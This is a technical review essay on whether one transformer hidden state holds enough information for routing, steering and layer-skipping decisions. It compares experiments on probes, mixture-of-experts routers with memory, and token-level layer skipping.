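*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports belief states in language models trained on ordinary text. When the models read output from hidden Markov models, linear probes could recover the belief states from their residual streams. In most of the combinations tested, small decoders trained on individual layers came closer to the true next-token probabilities than the models' own outputs did. Those hidden states therefore held predictive information that the models did not fully use.

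*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moved the test closer to real language by training a "student" model on text whose style depended on an unseen variable with eight states. A probe of the student's hidden states recovered a noisier version of the beliefs of an ideal observer with direct access to the model that generated the text. The student's R² was only about 0.08 higher than that of a control that had seen the eight states equally often, and the paper attributes the difference to the student's knowledge of how one state constrains the next. Training therefore seems to add something, but most of what the probe recovered here was available without that knowledge.

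### Comparing predictions with the exact answer

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a transformer could do the belief calculation for processes it had never seen. Each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five source states, five symbols and randomly drawn probabilities, so the network could not succeed by memorising one process. A header at the start of each sequence encoded those probabilities. The transformer had nine layers and 2.68 million parameters and trained on sequences with 20 predictions.

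The main measure was the entropy of the network's predictions, or their uncertainty in bits. With five possibilities, the exact answer has an entropy between 0 and 2.32 bits. The table gives the average error at the training length and beyond it, along with the error of a second transformer with no attention in its top two layers.

| Predictions per sequence | Full transformer | No attention in top two layers |
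|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 bits | 0.00157 bits |
| 30 | 0.0125 bits | 0.555 bits |
| 50 | 0.0288 bits | 1.79 bits |

At the training length, the full transformer was almost exact. At 50 predictions, its error was nearly 400 times larger, but still small compared with the error of about 0.4 bits for a similarly sized network without attention. The transformer's error grew smoothly past the training length, which Agarwal and colleagues take as strong evidence that it learned a general procedure.

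The transformer without late attention tests a single hidden state more directly. Its last two layers could not bring in information from other positions, so its prediction depended entirely on one hidden state after the seventh layer. At the training length, that vector contained nearly everything the measure could detect. Training can therefore put the necessary information into one position when the architecture requires it. On longer sequences the predictions collapsed, either because the vector no longer held the right information or because the top layers used it incorrectly. Either way, a router that had passed every test at length 20 could fail badly at length 50.

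The very small errors warrant caution. Two different predictions can have the same entropy, as 90–10 and 10–90 do. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions, but the two averages they report for the hidden Markov task are inconsistent. They report a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018, but by Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small would limit the total variation distance to about 0.007. Another transformer of almost the same size, which they used to compare architectures, had an entropy error of 0.049 bits at the training length. Near-perfect sufficiency is therefore possible, but similar networks can fall far short of it.

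### One summary for the future, another for the next step

Next-token prediction may require less information than a router needs. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) separates the two requirements in a setting simple enough to calculate exactly. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps, each to the left, right, up or down. In the simplest version, it chooses at random among all the paths that end back at the centre. The network receives up to the first eight moves and learns to predict each one from those before it.

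The time t and the position (x, y) are sufficient to determine the probabilities of all the walker's future moves. After right-right-up, for example, the walker is at (2, 1) with 17 steps left, and its next move is left with probability 0.31, down with 0.28, up with 0.22 and right with 0.19. Right-up-right and up-right-right lead to the same place at the same time, so they give the same probabilities for this move and every later one.

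Predicting only the next move takes less information than predicting the rest of the walk. A walker at the centre is equally likely to move in any of the four directions, whether it has made two moves or six. The rest of the walk differs, because one walker has 18 steps left and the other has 14, but a network trained only on the next move could treat the two cases as identical. The paper summarises the next-move probabilities with three numbers, called the effective field. These can be calculated from time and position, and different combinations of time and position can give the same three numbers.

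The researchers trained transformers with one or two layers on this version and on two others, one where the walker had two possible endpoints and one where it had to avoid obstacles. All the transformers reached the best possible loss. Immediately after the first attention step, linear probes could recover x/t, y/t and log t from the hidden state at the current position. These three numbers in turn explained between 86% and 99% of the variation in the hidden states, so the hidden states contained little besides time and position. By the final layer, they instead closely matched the effective field, though this was almost guaranteed because the network computes its output from them linearly.

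The obstacles made it possible to test whether the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next move. At (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), the walker could only go up or down, with the same probabilities at each position, but the probabilities of longer sequences of moves differed. The hidden states after attention still distinguished the three positions. According to the grid-walker paper, Shai and colleagues had similarly found that belief states remained readable even when they gave the same next-token prediction.

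The transformer seems to compute the position because doing so is convenient. In the simplest version, the attention head gave nearly equal weight to all earlier moves and averaged vectors that encoded their directions. The average of the moves is the position divided by the number of moves, so a single attention step discarded the order and produced the position. A transformer has no obvious need to store the position for later, because it can attend to the earlier moves again at the next step. Recurrent networks do need to store it, because they carry one running state from token to token. The 60 recurrent networks in the comparison predicted just as well and also held the position, but they mixed it with other information.

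The best layer for a router to read therefore depends on the decision. A router that had to judge where the walker would be in ten steps could easily read the position after attention, but linear probes recovered it much less accurately after the feed-forward part. The geometry of the hidden states also became more specific to the task after the feed-forward part. Two transformers trained on different versions of the task had similar hidden states after attention, with a similarity score of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 in most comparisons. Between a transformer trained on the simplest version and a one-layer network trained on the obstacle version, the score fell from 0.82 after attention to 0.43 after the feed-forward part.

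This is good evidence that next-token training can produce a summary of the whole future. But the researchers tested the networks on every possible prefix from the process they were trained on, not under changed conditions. The summary was also unusually easy to compute, since one round of averaging can produce it, and few decisions in a language model depend on something that simple.

### Control Reinforcement Learning

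This argument is harder to make for a controller added to a language model after training, because the model was not trained to supply the controller with information. In Control Reinforcement Learning, Cho and colleagues used one hidden state to decide how to steer Gemma-2 2B, a small Google language model.

The policy is a two-layer network that reads the hidden state and picks an SAE feature to amplify at each token. A second network, the critic, reads the same hidden state and predicts the reward, which is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the policy more likely to pick a feature again if it led to a higher reward than the critic predicted. Each task has its own policy, and a validation set determines which of the language model's layers to use.

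Cho and colleagues treat the hidden state as if it were the complete state. They acknowledge that the full problem depends on the history of the model's activations, which makes it a partially observable Markov decision process, a control problem in which the controller sees only part of the relevant state. The policy also acts before the model has selected its next token, although that token affects everything afterwards.

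They support this choice partly by citing the injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues, which does not show that a two-layer policy can extract what it needs. They also have the model always pick its most probable token, which removes randomness from the next step but gives the policy no extra information about earlier positions. Their main reason is that the approximation worked, so the case depends on the results.

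Scores rose on all eight benchmarks, though several gains were tiny. Accuracy rose by 3.31 points to 55.37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 1.03 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest gains were 5.69 points on ambiguous questions from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 7.66 points on HarmBench, which measures the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses. In Llama-3.1 8B, most gains were smaller, and the score on XSTest, which measures whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, fell by 1.90 points.

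Most of the MMLU gain came from fixing the format of the answers. The unsteered model sometimes responded with an asterisk or a blank space instead of A, B, C or D. Restricting it to the four letters raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%. The policy reached 55.55% in this comparison, so its advantage over the restricted model was 0.36 points, or about one question in 280.

Simpler ways of choosing a feature provide another check:

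| How the system chooses a feature | BBQ, ambiguous questions | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.17 | 41.46 |
| Random feature | 58.36 | 45.35 |
| Random feature, with mask | 60.16 | 46.96 |
| Most active feature | 59.94 | 48.03 |
| Learned policy, without mask | 62.55 | 48.67 |
| Learned policy, with mask | 65.86 | 49.12 |

On HarmBench, amplifying whichever feature was already most active produced 6.57 points of the 7.66-point gain. The remaining 1.09 points are less than the policy's standard deviation across three training runs (1.59). Amplifying a random feature produced about half of the gain, so much of the improvement seems to come from disturbing the model in any way. The same classifier judged refusals in both training and testing, and Cho and colleagues accept that the gain partly reflects this.

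The BBQ result is stronger. The learned policy beat amplifying the most active feature by 5.92 points, with a standard deviation of 3.03. This suggests that training helped, but the policy might have learned to favor a feature that helps on most questions regardless of the hidden state. The comparison doesn't include a policy that always amplifies the same well-chosen feature, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from using the hidden state.

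### What would test the assumption

Suppose a model scores 60 without steering and 66 with a policy that reads one hidden state. If the best policy with full information would score 67, the hidden state is close to decision-sufficient. If that policy would score 90, either the hidden state is missing much of the useful information or the first policy is failing to extract it. The gain from 60 to 66 doesn't distinguish these cases, so testing sufficiency requires a second policy that reads more, such as hidden states from other positions or layers, but chooses from the same features and edits the same layer with the same strength.

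The appendices to Control Reinforcement Learning report many variants, but none makes this comparison. The closest is a version that steers several layers at once, which raised the HarmBench score to 87.14. In the multi-layer design that Cho and colleagues describe in detail, the choice at each layer still depends only on that layer's hidden state. The model clearly receives more edits, however, with many per token instead of one. Random edits already increase refusals on this benchmark, so the stronger intervention could explain the improvement even if reading additional layers gave the system no better information for its choices.

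The mask in the table comes somewhat closer to adding information. It limits the policy to a small initial set of features and adds others once they become active during the response, so the final choice depends on the response's history as well as the current hidden state. But the mask made a clear difference only on BBQ, where the model generates a single token and there is no history to record. On HarmBench, where responses run to 32 tokens, it added 0.45 points, which is well within the variation between runs. The mask also restricts the policy's options without giving it any new input, so a small effect doesn't show that history is unimportant.

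The hidden state may not be a good enough summary for every task. On BBQ, the critic predicted higher rewards for questions where steering corrected a wrong answer than for those where it made a right answer wrong, but on MMLU its predictions for the two groups were indistinguishable. Cho and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to the critic and suggest giving it richer features. Another possible explanation is that the hidden state lacks the information that separates the two groups. Because the critic reads only the hidden state, its predictions can't show which explanation is right.

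## The case that one hidden state leaves out what a decision needs

The third view is that one vector, from one position at one layer, is too small a part of the network's state to base a routing decision on. It leaves out the hidden states at other positions, the outputs of earlier layers, and any separate record of how the network has routed the token so far. Researchers have built networks that use some of these as extra inputs, so we can check whether the inputs helped and whether the hidden state lacked the information in them.

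### The other positions

*You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (Gerasimov, Aksenov et al., 2025) contrasts recurrent networks, which compress their history into one running vector, with transformers, which can attend to all past tokens directly. If an attention head at layer 20 can retrieve a detail from the position where it first appeared, training puts little pressure on the model to copy that detail to the last position by layer 10. A router that reads the last position at layer 10 may then have to make its decision without that detail.

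An attention head multiplies each position's hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At position t it computes

output_t = Σ_j w_tj v_j, where w_t = softmax over j ≤ t of (q_t · k_j / √d).

Here d is the length of a key. The query q_t comes from position t alone, but the keys k_j and values v_j come from every position up to t.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and each token's hidden state contains one relevant number, its content. In the next layer, one head uses these contents as its values. At the second position, it always gives the first token a score of 1.1 and the second a score of 0, so the softmax weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The layer adds the head's output to the second token's content. A router then picks expert 1 if the result is positive and expert 2 if it is negative.

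| Run | First content | Second content | Head output | New second content | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | −4 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| A, with B's second hidden state | −4 | 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Prompt C | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Copying B's second hidden state into the run on A doesn't produce B's route, because the head still reads −4 from the first position. The copied state was enough to tell A from B, but it didn't determine what the network did next. To get B's route, we would have to copy the first position as well, which means copying the whole layer state.

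Prompt C's second hidden state is identical to A's, yet the next router picks a different expert for C, so the second hidden state has lost information needed to predict that choice. The injectivity theorem implies that two prompts almost never have identical hidden states once attention has mixed the positions. But the copying result holds even if every prompt has a unique hidden state.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a model generates text. Suppose someone replaces the last token's hidden state at layer 10 of a 32-layer model after a 1,000-token prompt. The edit changes the keys and values at that position from layer 11 onwards, but every later token can still attend to the unchanged keys and values at the other 999 positions. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their steering problem as partially observable.

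This is a strong argument against treating one vector as the cause of everything that follows. It is a weaker argument about routing quality, because the best expert for a token may depend little on the rest of the prompt.

### Earlier layers

A router that reads every position still gets the output of only one layer. In a standard transformer, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. If layer 20 needs something that layer 3 computed, the residual stream must carry it through every layer between, in a fixed-length vector that also holds those layers' own results. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this creates pressure towards representation collapse, in which different tokens or features become indistinguishable in deeper layers. They cite a proof by Barbero and colleagues (2024) that a decoder-only transformer can produce arbitrarily close final-token vectors for different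 inputs.

Their remedy, Layer-Integrated Memory (LIMe), lets attention read earlier layers directly. A standard transformer already stores each layer's keys and values during training and generation. In LIMe, head h at layer ℓ uses a weighted sum of the stored keys from all heads h′ at all layers ℓ′ up to its own:

K̃_(ℓ,h) = Σ_(ℓ′≤ℓ) Σ_(h′) R_(ℓ′,h′,h) K_(ℓ′,h′).

It combines the values with the same weights R, then applies ordinary attention. Gerasimov and colleagues call R a router, although its weights are fixed after training and are the same for every input. A model with 16 layers and 32 heads needs about 140,000 of these weights, a negligible addition to a billion parameters.

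They compared LIMe with standard transformers based on the Llama design:

| Test | Standard | LIMe |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven benchmarks, 1 billion parameters | 50.29 | 54.21 |
| GSM8K school mathematics, after fine-tuning | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| ProsQA, which requires searching a graph of statements | 69.4 | 77.8 |
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 41.3 | 71.6 |

Nearly half of the gain on the seven benchmarks comes from one reading test, MultiRC, on which the standard model scored 43.24, below the 50 expected from guessing. In general language modelling, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell by only about 1%. The arithmetic gain was much larger, but those models had only four layers and 32 numbers per hidden state, which left unusually little room to store information. When the arithmetic problems had four numbers to combine instead of six, the two designs performed similarly.

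Comparing models of different depths controls better for size. A 64-layer LIMe model reached a lower training loss than a standard 128-layer model with roughly twice the parameters and computation. The learned weights also show that LIMe's final layers make substantial use of the first two sets of stored keys and values.

These results suggest that access to earlier layers is useful, but the evidence that hidden states had collapsed is weak. Gerasimov and colleagues collected 1,668 occurrences each of "is", "are", "was" and "were" and trained classifiers to tell them apart. The classifiers were almost perfect on value vectors from LIMe's later layers and much less accurate on the standard model's value vectors. But on hidden states, which a router takes as input, they were sometimes less accurate for LIMe than for the standard model. LIMe's value vectors were also more varied by one measure,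 but that measure showed no significant difference between the two models' hidden states.

In a standard transformer, a value vector is a linear projection of a hidden state, so it can lose a distinction that the hidden state retains. In another of their tests, they trained probes to judge whether a sentence was grammatical from vectors averaged over its tokens. At layer 16 of the standard model, the probes were right 88.0% of the time with hidden states and 86.4% with values. Accuracy with hidden states had been 91.4% at layer 10, so grammaticality became somewhat harder to read with depth but remained largely readable.

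LIMe may also help by making training easier. Its connections give the gradient, which determines how each weight changes, a direct path back to earlier layers. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation may contribute to collapse, and they credit LIMe with improving both optimisation and capacity. We therefore can't infer from a lower loss how much information the standard model's later layers had been missing.

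### A memory for the router

Other designs leave attention unchanged and give the router its own memory. *Layerwise Recurrent Router for Mixture-of-Experts* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2024) explains why this might help. The residual stream could carry a record of a token's earlier routes, but training mainly rewards predicting the next token, so the record must compete for space with the other information used for prediction.

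*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, from September 2026, describes a router that reads two vectors. For the hidden state x and the routing state s at layer ℓ, the scores of the 16 experts are

z_ℓ = W_x x_ℓ + W_s s_ℓ + b.

The router sends the token to the two experts with the highest scores. The routing state s_ℓ has 128 numbers, all starting at zero for each token. After each MoE layer, a small network computes an update u_ℓ, with entries between −1 and 1, from the output of a shared expert that processes every token. The new routing state is s_ℓ + u_ℓ, with each entry clipped to the range −5 to 5. The experts don't take the routing state as input, so it can affect the output only by changing which experts run and how much weight each one gets.

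Suppose the hidden state gives two experts scores of 1.0 and 0.6, while the routing state contributes −0.3 and 0.4. The totals are 0.7 and 1.0, so the routing state has reversed their order. Suppressing the routing state's contribution entirely changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in models built from SmolLM2 and 69.9% in models built from Gemma. These are averages over three training runs, which gave similar results.

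Huang and Lim (2026), in *Functional Cross-layer Experts Routing for One-step Diffusion Distillation*, use a similar idea to generate images. A diffusion model normally turns noise into an image over many steps, and their October 2026 system does it in one pass through a transformer. In 13 of its layers, the feed-forward part has one shared slice and seven optional ones, and a router picks four of the seven for each image token. The score of an optional slice is

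r = w_h · LN(h) + w_c · c + γ w_s · s,

where LN rescales the hidden state h, c encodes the text prompt, and s summarises what earlier layers have computed for this image. The coefficient γ starts near zero, so the router initially relies on current content.

The summary s comes from a small matrix M that changes as the image passes through the network. At each routed layer, the system computes a key and a value from the change in the hidden state since the previous routed layer. It updates M with one gradient step to bring M times the key closer to the value, then multiplies M by a query computed from the current hidden state to get s. The system resets M to the same starting value for each image.

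All three memories record earlier layers, not earlier tokens. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) carries router memory from token to token, which is closer to what the argument about other positions requires.

### Using an input is different from needing it

The suppression test shows that trained routers depend on the routing state, but not that the hidden state lacked the information the routing state supplied. Suppose the routing state s is an exact copy of the hidden state x, and training gives expert 1 the score 0.1x + 0.9s, while expert 2 always scores 0.3. When x = 0.5, expert 1 scores 0.5 and is chosen. Without the s term, its score falls to 0.05 and expert 2 is chosen instead. The choice changes even though s contained nothing new, and a router trained on x alone could have learned to score expert 1 as x and make the same choices as the original router.

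A better test is to train a second model whose router never has the extra input. The persistent-state experiments included this comparison, with the same experts and about 31 billion training tokens for both versions. With the routing state, perplexity was 0.19% higher for SmolLM2 and 0.06% lower for Gemma, where the 95% interval ran from −0.45% to +0.32%. Average scores on four benchmarks fell by 0.05 and 0.16 points, and both intervals included zero. The ordinary routers did about as well, despite having slightly fewer parameters. The routing state was meant to make routing easier to audit, not to improve it, so these results don't show that the design failed at its purpose.

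Another version of exactly equal size overwrote the routing state at each layer, so the router saw only the latest update. Its perplexity was 0.52% above the ordinary model's for SmolLM2 and 0.30% above for Gemma. Accumulating the history lowered perplexity by about a third of a percent compared with overwriting it, but gave no clear advantage over having no routing state.

Qiu and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with their recurrent router, RMoE. It compresses the hidden state to 128 numbers, and a small network called a gated recurrent unit combines these with a memory from the previous MoE layer. The router's only input is the updated memory. The equal-size control keeps every component but replaces the previous layer's memory with the same starting value each time. The table gives the prediction error on Enwik8, a set of Wikipedia text, for models with about 36 million parameters.

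| Router | Bits per character (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Fixed random | 1.135 |
| Standard linear | 1.128 |
| Larger two-layer network | 1.137 |
| RMoE, no memory passed between layers | 1.123 |
| RMoE, memory passed but gradient cut | 1.133 |
| RMoE | 1.116 |

Passing the memory accounts for 0.007 of RMoE's 0.012-bit advantage over the standard router. In a smaller model with about 15 million parameters, RMoE beat its equal-size control by 0.013 bits but the standard router by only 0.001. These differences are small and have no error bars, though RMoE also beat the control in models of up to 32 layers.

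The row with the gradient cut makes the gain harder to attribute to missing information. In that run, each router still received the memory from earlier layers, but gradients could not flow back through it, and the result was worse than passing no memory. If the routers had only lacked a record of earlier layers, providing one should have helped. But cutting the gradient also prevents earlier layers from learning to supply information that later routers can use, so the memory may have held little of value. The experiment shows that RMoE's gain depends on the extra training signal, which could improve the routers directly or improve the memory's contents.

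RMoE's results at larger scale don't settle whether one hidden state leaves out what a routing decision needs. In a model with 0.91 billion parameters, RMoE raised the average score on five benchmarks from 54.26 to 55.31. The score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose by 5.84 points, while the average of the other four fell slightly. The comparison was with the standard router and included no equal-size control. Qiu and colleagues also report gains of more than a point on harder benchmarks with a 15-billion-parameter model.

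The fixed random router scored only 0.007 bits worse than the trained standard router, presumably because the experts learn to handle whatever tokens they receive. Overall prediction error is therefore an insensitive measure of routing quality in all these comparisons. Two routers can lead to equally good models even if one would choose much better among a given set of experts, so the near-equal perplexities in the persistent-state experiments are only weak evidence that the hidden state was sufficient for choosing the best route.

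Huang and Lim avoided this problem by freezing the experts and changing only what the router could read. They measured how often the router ranked the more useful of two candidate responses higher, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.569 with the current hidden state and text prompt, and 0.585 when the history was added. The interval for the difference included zero, and Huang and Lim conclude that they have not shown that the router needs the history. They also discarded an earlier comparison because of a defect in how the experiment matched results to the router's actions.

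Huang and Lim's system scored 0.8220 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, compared with 0.7865 for a one-step model without optional slices. This comparison does not help isolate the effect, because a version with three optional slices instead of four scored 0.7812, so the amount of computation mattered a great deal. Huang and Lim also list nine router designs, some with history and some without, but give no scores for them.

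Both ranking scores are also close to chance. The router may be poor at using its inputs, or those inputs may lack most of what determines which response is better. The router also had the text prompt as a separate input, so even the 0.569 doesn't measure the hidden state alone.

### The reply that the memory only makes information easier to reach

Defenders of the hidden state can accept that a memory helps and still argue that the hidden state lacked no information. In the language models, the memory for a token depends only on the text up to that token. If the hidden state identifies that text, as the injectivity theorem implies, it also determines the memory. The memory then adds no information, but it may put the information a router needs into a form that one matrix multiplication can use.

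In the persistent-state experiments, the researchers tested this by training probes to predict which expert a later router would rank first, using either the 128-number routing state or a 128-number projection of the same model's hidden state. They counted only tokens for which the numbers of the two selected experts differed between the earlier and later layers. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

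| Training examples | SmolLM2, routing state | SmolLM2, hidden state | Gemma, routing state | Gemma, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79.28 | 77.76 | 74.95 | 78.19 |
| 100,000 | 81.06 | 82.21 | 77.15 | 82.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 81.25 | 83.37 | 77.41 | 84.10 |

The SmolLM2 results fit the reply well. The routing state gave better predictions with few examples, but the hidden state did better with more, as we would expect if both contained the information and it was easier to learn from the routing state. In Gemma the hidden state gave better predictions throughout, so the routing state wasn't even easier to learn from. However, the probes predicted only which route the router took, and a hidden state can contain enough information to predict that without containing enough to determine which route the router should take.

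One of Qiu and colleagues' results counts against the reply. If the standard router's only problem were that a linear rule can't extract what it needs, a larger, nonlinear router should have done better, but the error was 1.137 bits with the larger router and 1.128 with the standard one. Defenders of the reply can answer that the larger router was harder to train, which would fit the importance of the gradient in RMoE.

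The reply also holds only if the hidden state still contains the information somewhere. It can fail in Phan and colleagues' forecasting networks, where normalisation discards each window's mean and scale before the network computes its first hidden state.

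## What routers that read hidden states have achieved

Giving a router information beyond the hidden state has produced small and uncertain gains. The opposite experiment replaces the hidden state with the same vector for every input. The router can still learn a useful general policy, such as skipping layer 14 half of the time, but it cannot adapt to the input. If a router that reads the hidden state does no better than this, it produces a route without identifying the best one for each input.

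Suppose a layer helps 40 of every 100 tokens, and the computing budget allows it to run on 40. A blind router, which picks 40% of tokens at random, will on average pick 16 of the 40 tokens the layer helps. A router that can identify those tokens from their hidden states will pick all 40. But if the layer helps every token equally, both routers do equally well, so a good score for the second router isn't evidence that it learned anything useful from the hidden state.

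### Skipping layers token by token

Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues ran this experiment in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (2024). They used OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer language model, which they fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses. They attached a controller to every layer except the first and last. Each controller was a single linear layer that turned the current token's hidden state into two scores, one for running the transformer layer and one for skipping it. The choice between them included some random noise. Training penalised both prediction errors and the number of layers run, and they varied the second penalty to get models that skipped more or fewer layers.

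The comparison models had the same controllers and training, but every controller received a vector of ones instead of the hidden state, so it could learn only how often to skip its layer. Reading the hidden state did not improve text quality by a statistically significant amount for a given number of layers, and the two kinds of controller skipped each layer at similar rates. The language model's weights changed along with the controllers, which might have made the hidden states harder to learn from. Glavas and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a frozen model, OPT-350M. The hidden state again gave no significant advantage, except when the model ran about 16 of its 24 layers.

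Earlier skipping systems beat random and fixed schedules, but Glavas and colleagues point out that the systems' designers had not compared them with a learned skip rate for each layer. The gains may have come from learning which layers matter on average.

Glavas and colleagues also estimated how much computation a better router could save. They generated four responses to each prompt, one with all 24 layers and the others with 12, 8 and 4 evenly spaced layers. An oracle then used the scores of the finished responses to pick one per prompt, maximizing average ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer, within a computing budget. The full model scored 0.342 and the four-layer version 0.249. The oracle matched the full model with an average of 5.6 layers, using the four-layer version for 69.6% of prompts.

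Some of this advantage is luck, because the oracle chooses after seeing the scores. If two models each answer a random half of all questions correctly, an oracle that picks a correct answer whenever either model has one scores 75%. No router could beat 50% with these models, because nothing in a question indicates which one will succeed.

To estimate the effect of luck, Glavas and colleagues built a second oracle, which picks the best response to each prompt but cannot save computation on one prompt to spend it on another. At a budget of eight layers, the original oracle beat the second by more than the second beat the plain eight-layer model. This suggests that matching computation to prompts could bring real savings. But at that budget the original oracle chose among four responses and the second between only two, so some of the difference may still be luck. Neither oracle read a hidden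 state, so the experiment doesn't show that a router could achieve these savings by reading one.

### Why experts may be easier to choose

Linear routers like these controllers work well in MoE networks. Glavas and colleagues conjecture that this is because an MoE router only has to divide tokens consistently and evenly, since the experts train alongside it and specialise in whatever they receive. A skip controller, by contrast, has to predict whether the next token will still be correct if the network skips a layer with thousands of times more parameters than the controller, using a hidden state that training did not shape for this purpose.

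If the conjecture is right, joint training makes the router's choice the best one. For example, if a router sends every token whose hidden state starts with a positive number to expert 1, that expert becomes good at those tokens, even if it started out no better than the others. This would explain why Qiu and colleagues' fixed random router did almost as well as their trained one, while Huang and Lim's router did little better than guessing when it had to choose among frozen experts.

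Joint training can't be the whole explanation, though. In the main experiment on OPT-1.3B, the language model also trained alongside the controllers, and the hidden state still didn't help. One difference is that the controllers choose between running a layer and skipping it, and a skip cannot specialise. Another is that the controllers were added after pretraining had already given every layer a role, and they trained for at most three passes through the data.

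### Labelling good routes by search

*Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) gave routers a more direct training signal by searching for good routes before training. Each layer of a frozen language model could be skipped, executed once or executed twice. For each training question, a tree search tried up to 50 routes and kept the shortest one it found that gave the correct answer. This produced 4,000 labelled examples from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and DART, a set of mathematics problems. About 30% of the routes corrected a wrong answer, and the rest kept a right answer while using fewer layers.

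Each layer's router is a small two-layer network. It divides the whole prompt into eight windows of tokens, averages the previous layer's hidden states within each window, scores the three options for each average, and then averages the scores. The routers each choose an option once per prompt, and their choices apply to the entire response.

Routing raised accuracy on ARC and DART by an average of 2.25 points across six models. It reduced computation only slightly. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, layer executions per DART problem fell from 422.0 to 413.3, about 2%. On eight benchmarks outside the training data, accuracy fell by an average of 0.85 points.

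Heakl and colleagues also compare their routers with ShortGPT, a fixed policy that permanently removes the layers it rates least important. On GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ShortGPT scored 53.6% and Dr.LLM scored 74.9%. But ShortGPT had removed four of the 32 layers (12.5%), while Dr.LLM cut only about 3% of layer executions on DART in a model of that size. The difference in scores therefore reflects how much each method removed as well as how it selected what to remove.

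A more informative experiment retrained the routers in the 3-billion-parameter model on a different input:

| What the routers read | ARC | DART |
|---|---|---|
| No routing | 73.5 | 35.2 |
| Token embeddings | 70.9 | 30.0 |
| Previous layer's hidden states | 74.5 | 38.6 |

Heakl and colleagues conclude that the routers use the model's internal state, not just the type of question. The result shows that the network's processing made the prompt more useful to a small router. However, the routers that read embeddings also had information about the prompt. The embeddings at all positions contain the whole prompt, although averaging them discards the order of tokens within each window.

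A blind router could match the model without routing by executing every layer once. The embedding routers did worse than that, perhaps because the training loss gives extra weight to the rare labels for skipping and repeating, which encourages the router to skip or repeat layers even when the evidence for doing so is weak. The table doesn't include a router with a constant input, which could learn a single route for all prompts. The trained routers often repeated late layers, especially on mathematics problems. If the same repetition helps most problems, a fixed route might produce much of the gain.

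The routers made the same decision for different prompts 80–89% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a fixed route. Skips made up only 7.6% of actions and repeats 2.3%, and choices made independently at those rates would agree about 82% of the time.

### Approximating a layer before deciding to skip it

In *Informed Routing in LLMs*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced skipped computations with estimates of their outputs. They gave the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer their own forecasters, small linear networks that estimate a part's output from its input. In Llama-3.1-8B, each forecaster compresses a vector of 4,096 numbers to 100 and expands it again. Training all 64 forecasters took less than five minutes. Routers then learned to choose between the full computation and the forecast based on each token's hidden state. Their training combined next-token prediction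 with a penalty for missing a target amount of skipped computation. An optional last stage fine-tuned the language model.

The forecasters show that, for some tokens, a small linear network can anticipate what a large layer will do, contrary to the conjecture that a small controller cannot. In Han and colleagues' comparison, 22.34% of vectors stayed very close to the full model's when forecasts were used, up from 7.08% with plain skipping.

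The table gives average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks when each method removes 25% or 40% of the computation. SkipGPT uses the same kind of router but skips without a forecast, and the two systems add almost the same number of parameters. ShortGPT's scores include fine-tuning.

| Method | 25% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, nothing removed | 72.80 | 72.80 |
| ShortGPT (same layers for every token) | 62.35 | 54.35 |
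| SkipGPT, routers only | 51.23 | 46.75 |
| SkipGPT, after fine-tuning | 60.43 | 58.85 |
| Informed routing, routers only | 64.62 | 56.02 |
| Informed routing, after fine-tuning | 66.16 | 60.24 |

At 25%, the forecasts raised the routers-only score by more than 13 points, although the routers still read the token's hidden state. A hidden-state router can therefore do badly because of the options it chooses between. Even fine-tuned routers without forecasts did worse than ShortGPT's fixed choice of layers at 25%, though they did better at 40%.

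Informed routing beat ShortGPT's fixed choice at both levels, but ShortGPT had no forecasters. A fair comparison would be with a method that also uses forecasters but replaces the same parts for every token. Han and colleagues mention one such method, LLM-Streamline, which replaces a run of consecutive layers with a smaller model, but give no scores for it. The forecasts clearly helped, but we don't know how much the choice of tokens added.

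### Learned gates and token identity

*Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) trains the routing end to end, without search or a separate forecasting stage. Its method, Token-Selective Attention, scales each layer's update to a token by a gate that reads the token's current hidden state. If h_l is that hidden state, F_l the update and g_l the gate, then

h_(l+1) = h_l + g_l(h_l) · F_l.

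A gate near zero leaves the token almost unchanged. Even without a penalty for using more layers, the gates learned to skip 20% of the layer updates across all tokens. At the same efficiency, the method also produced better results than early exit, which stops at some layer and omits all later ones.

Neither result isolates the benefit of reading the hidden state. Gates that closed for every token in one-fifth of the layers would also skip 20% of the updates. Early exit is a weak control because a system can improve on it without adapting to the input. Glavas and colleagues found that skipping evenly spaced layers, the same ones for every token, preserved the final hidden state better than early exit did.

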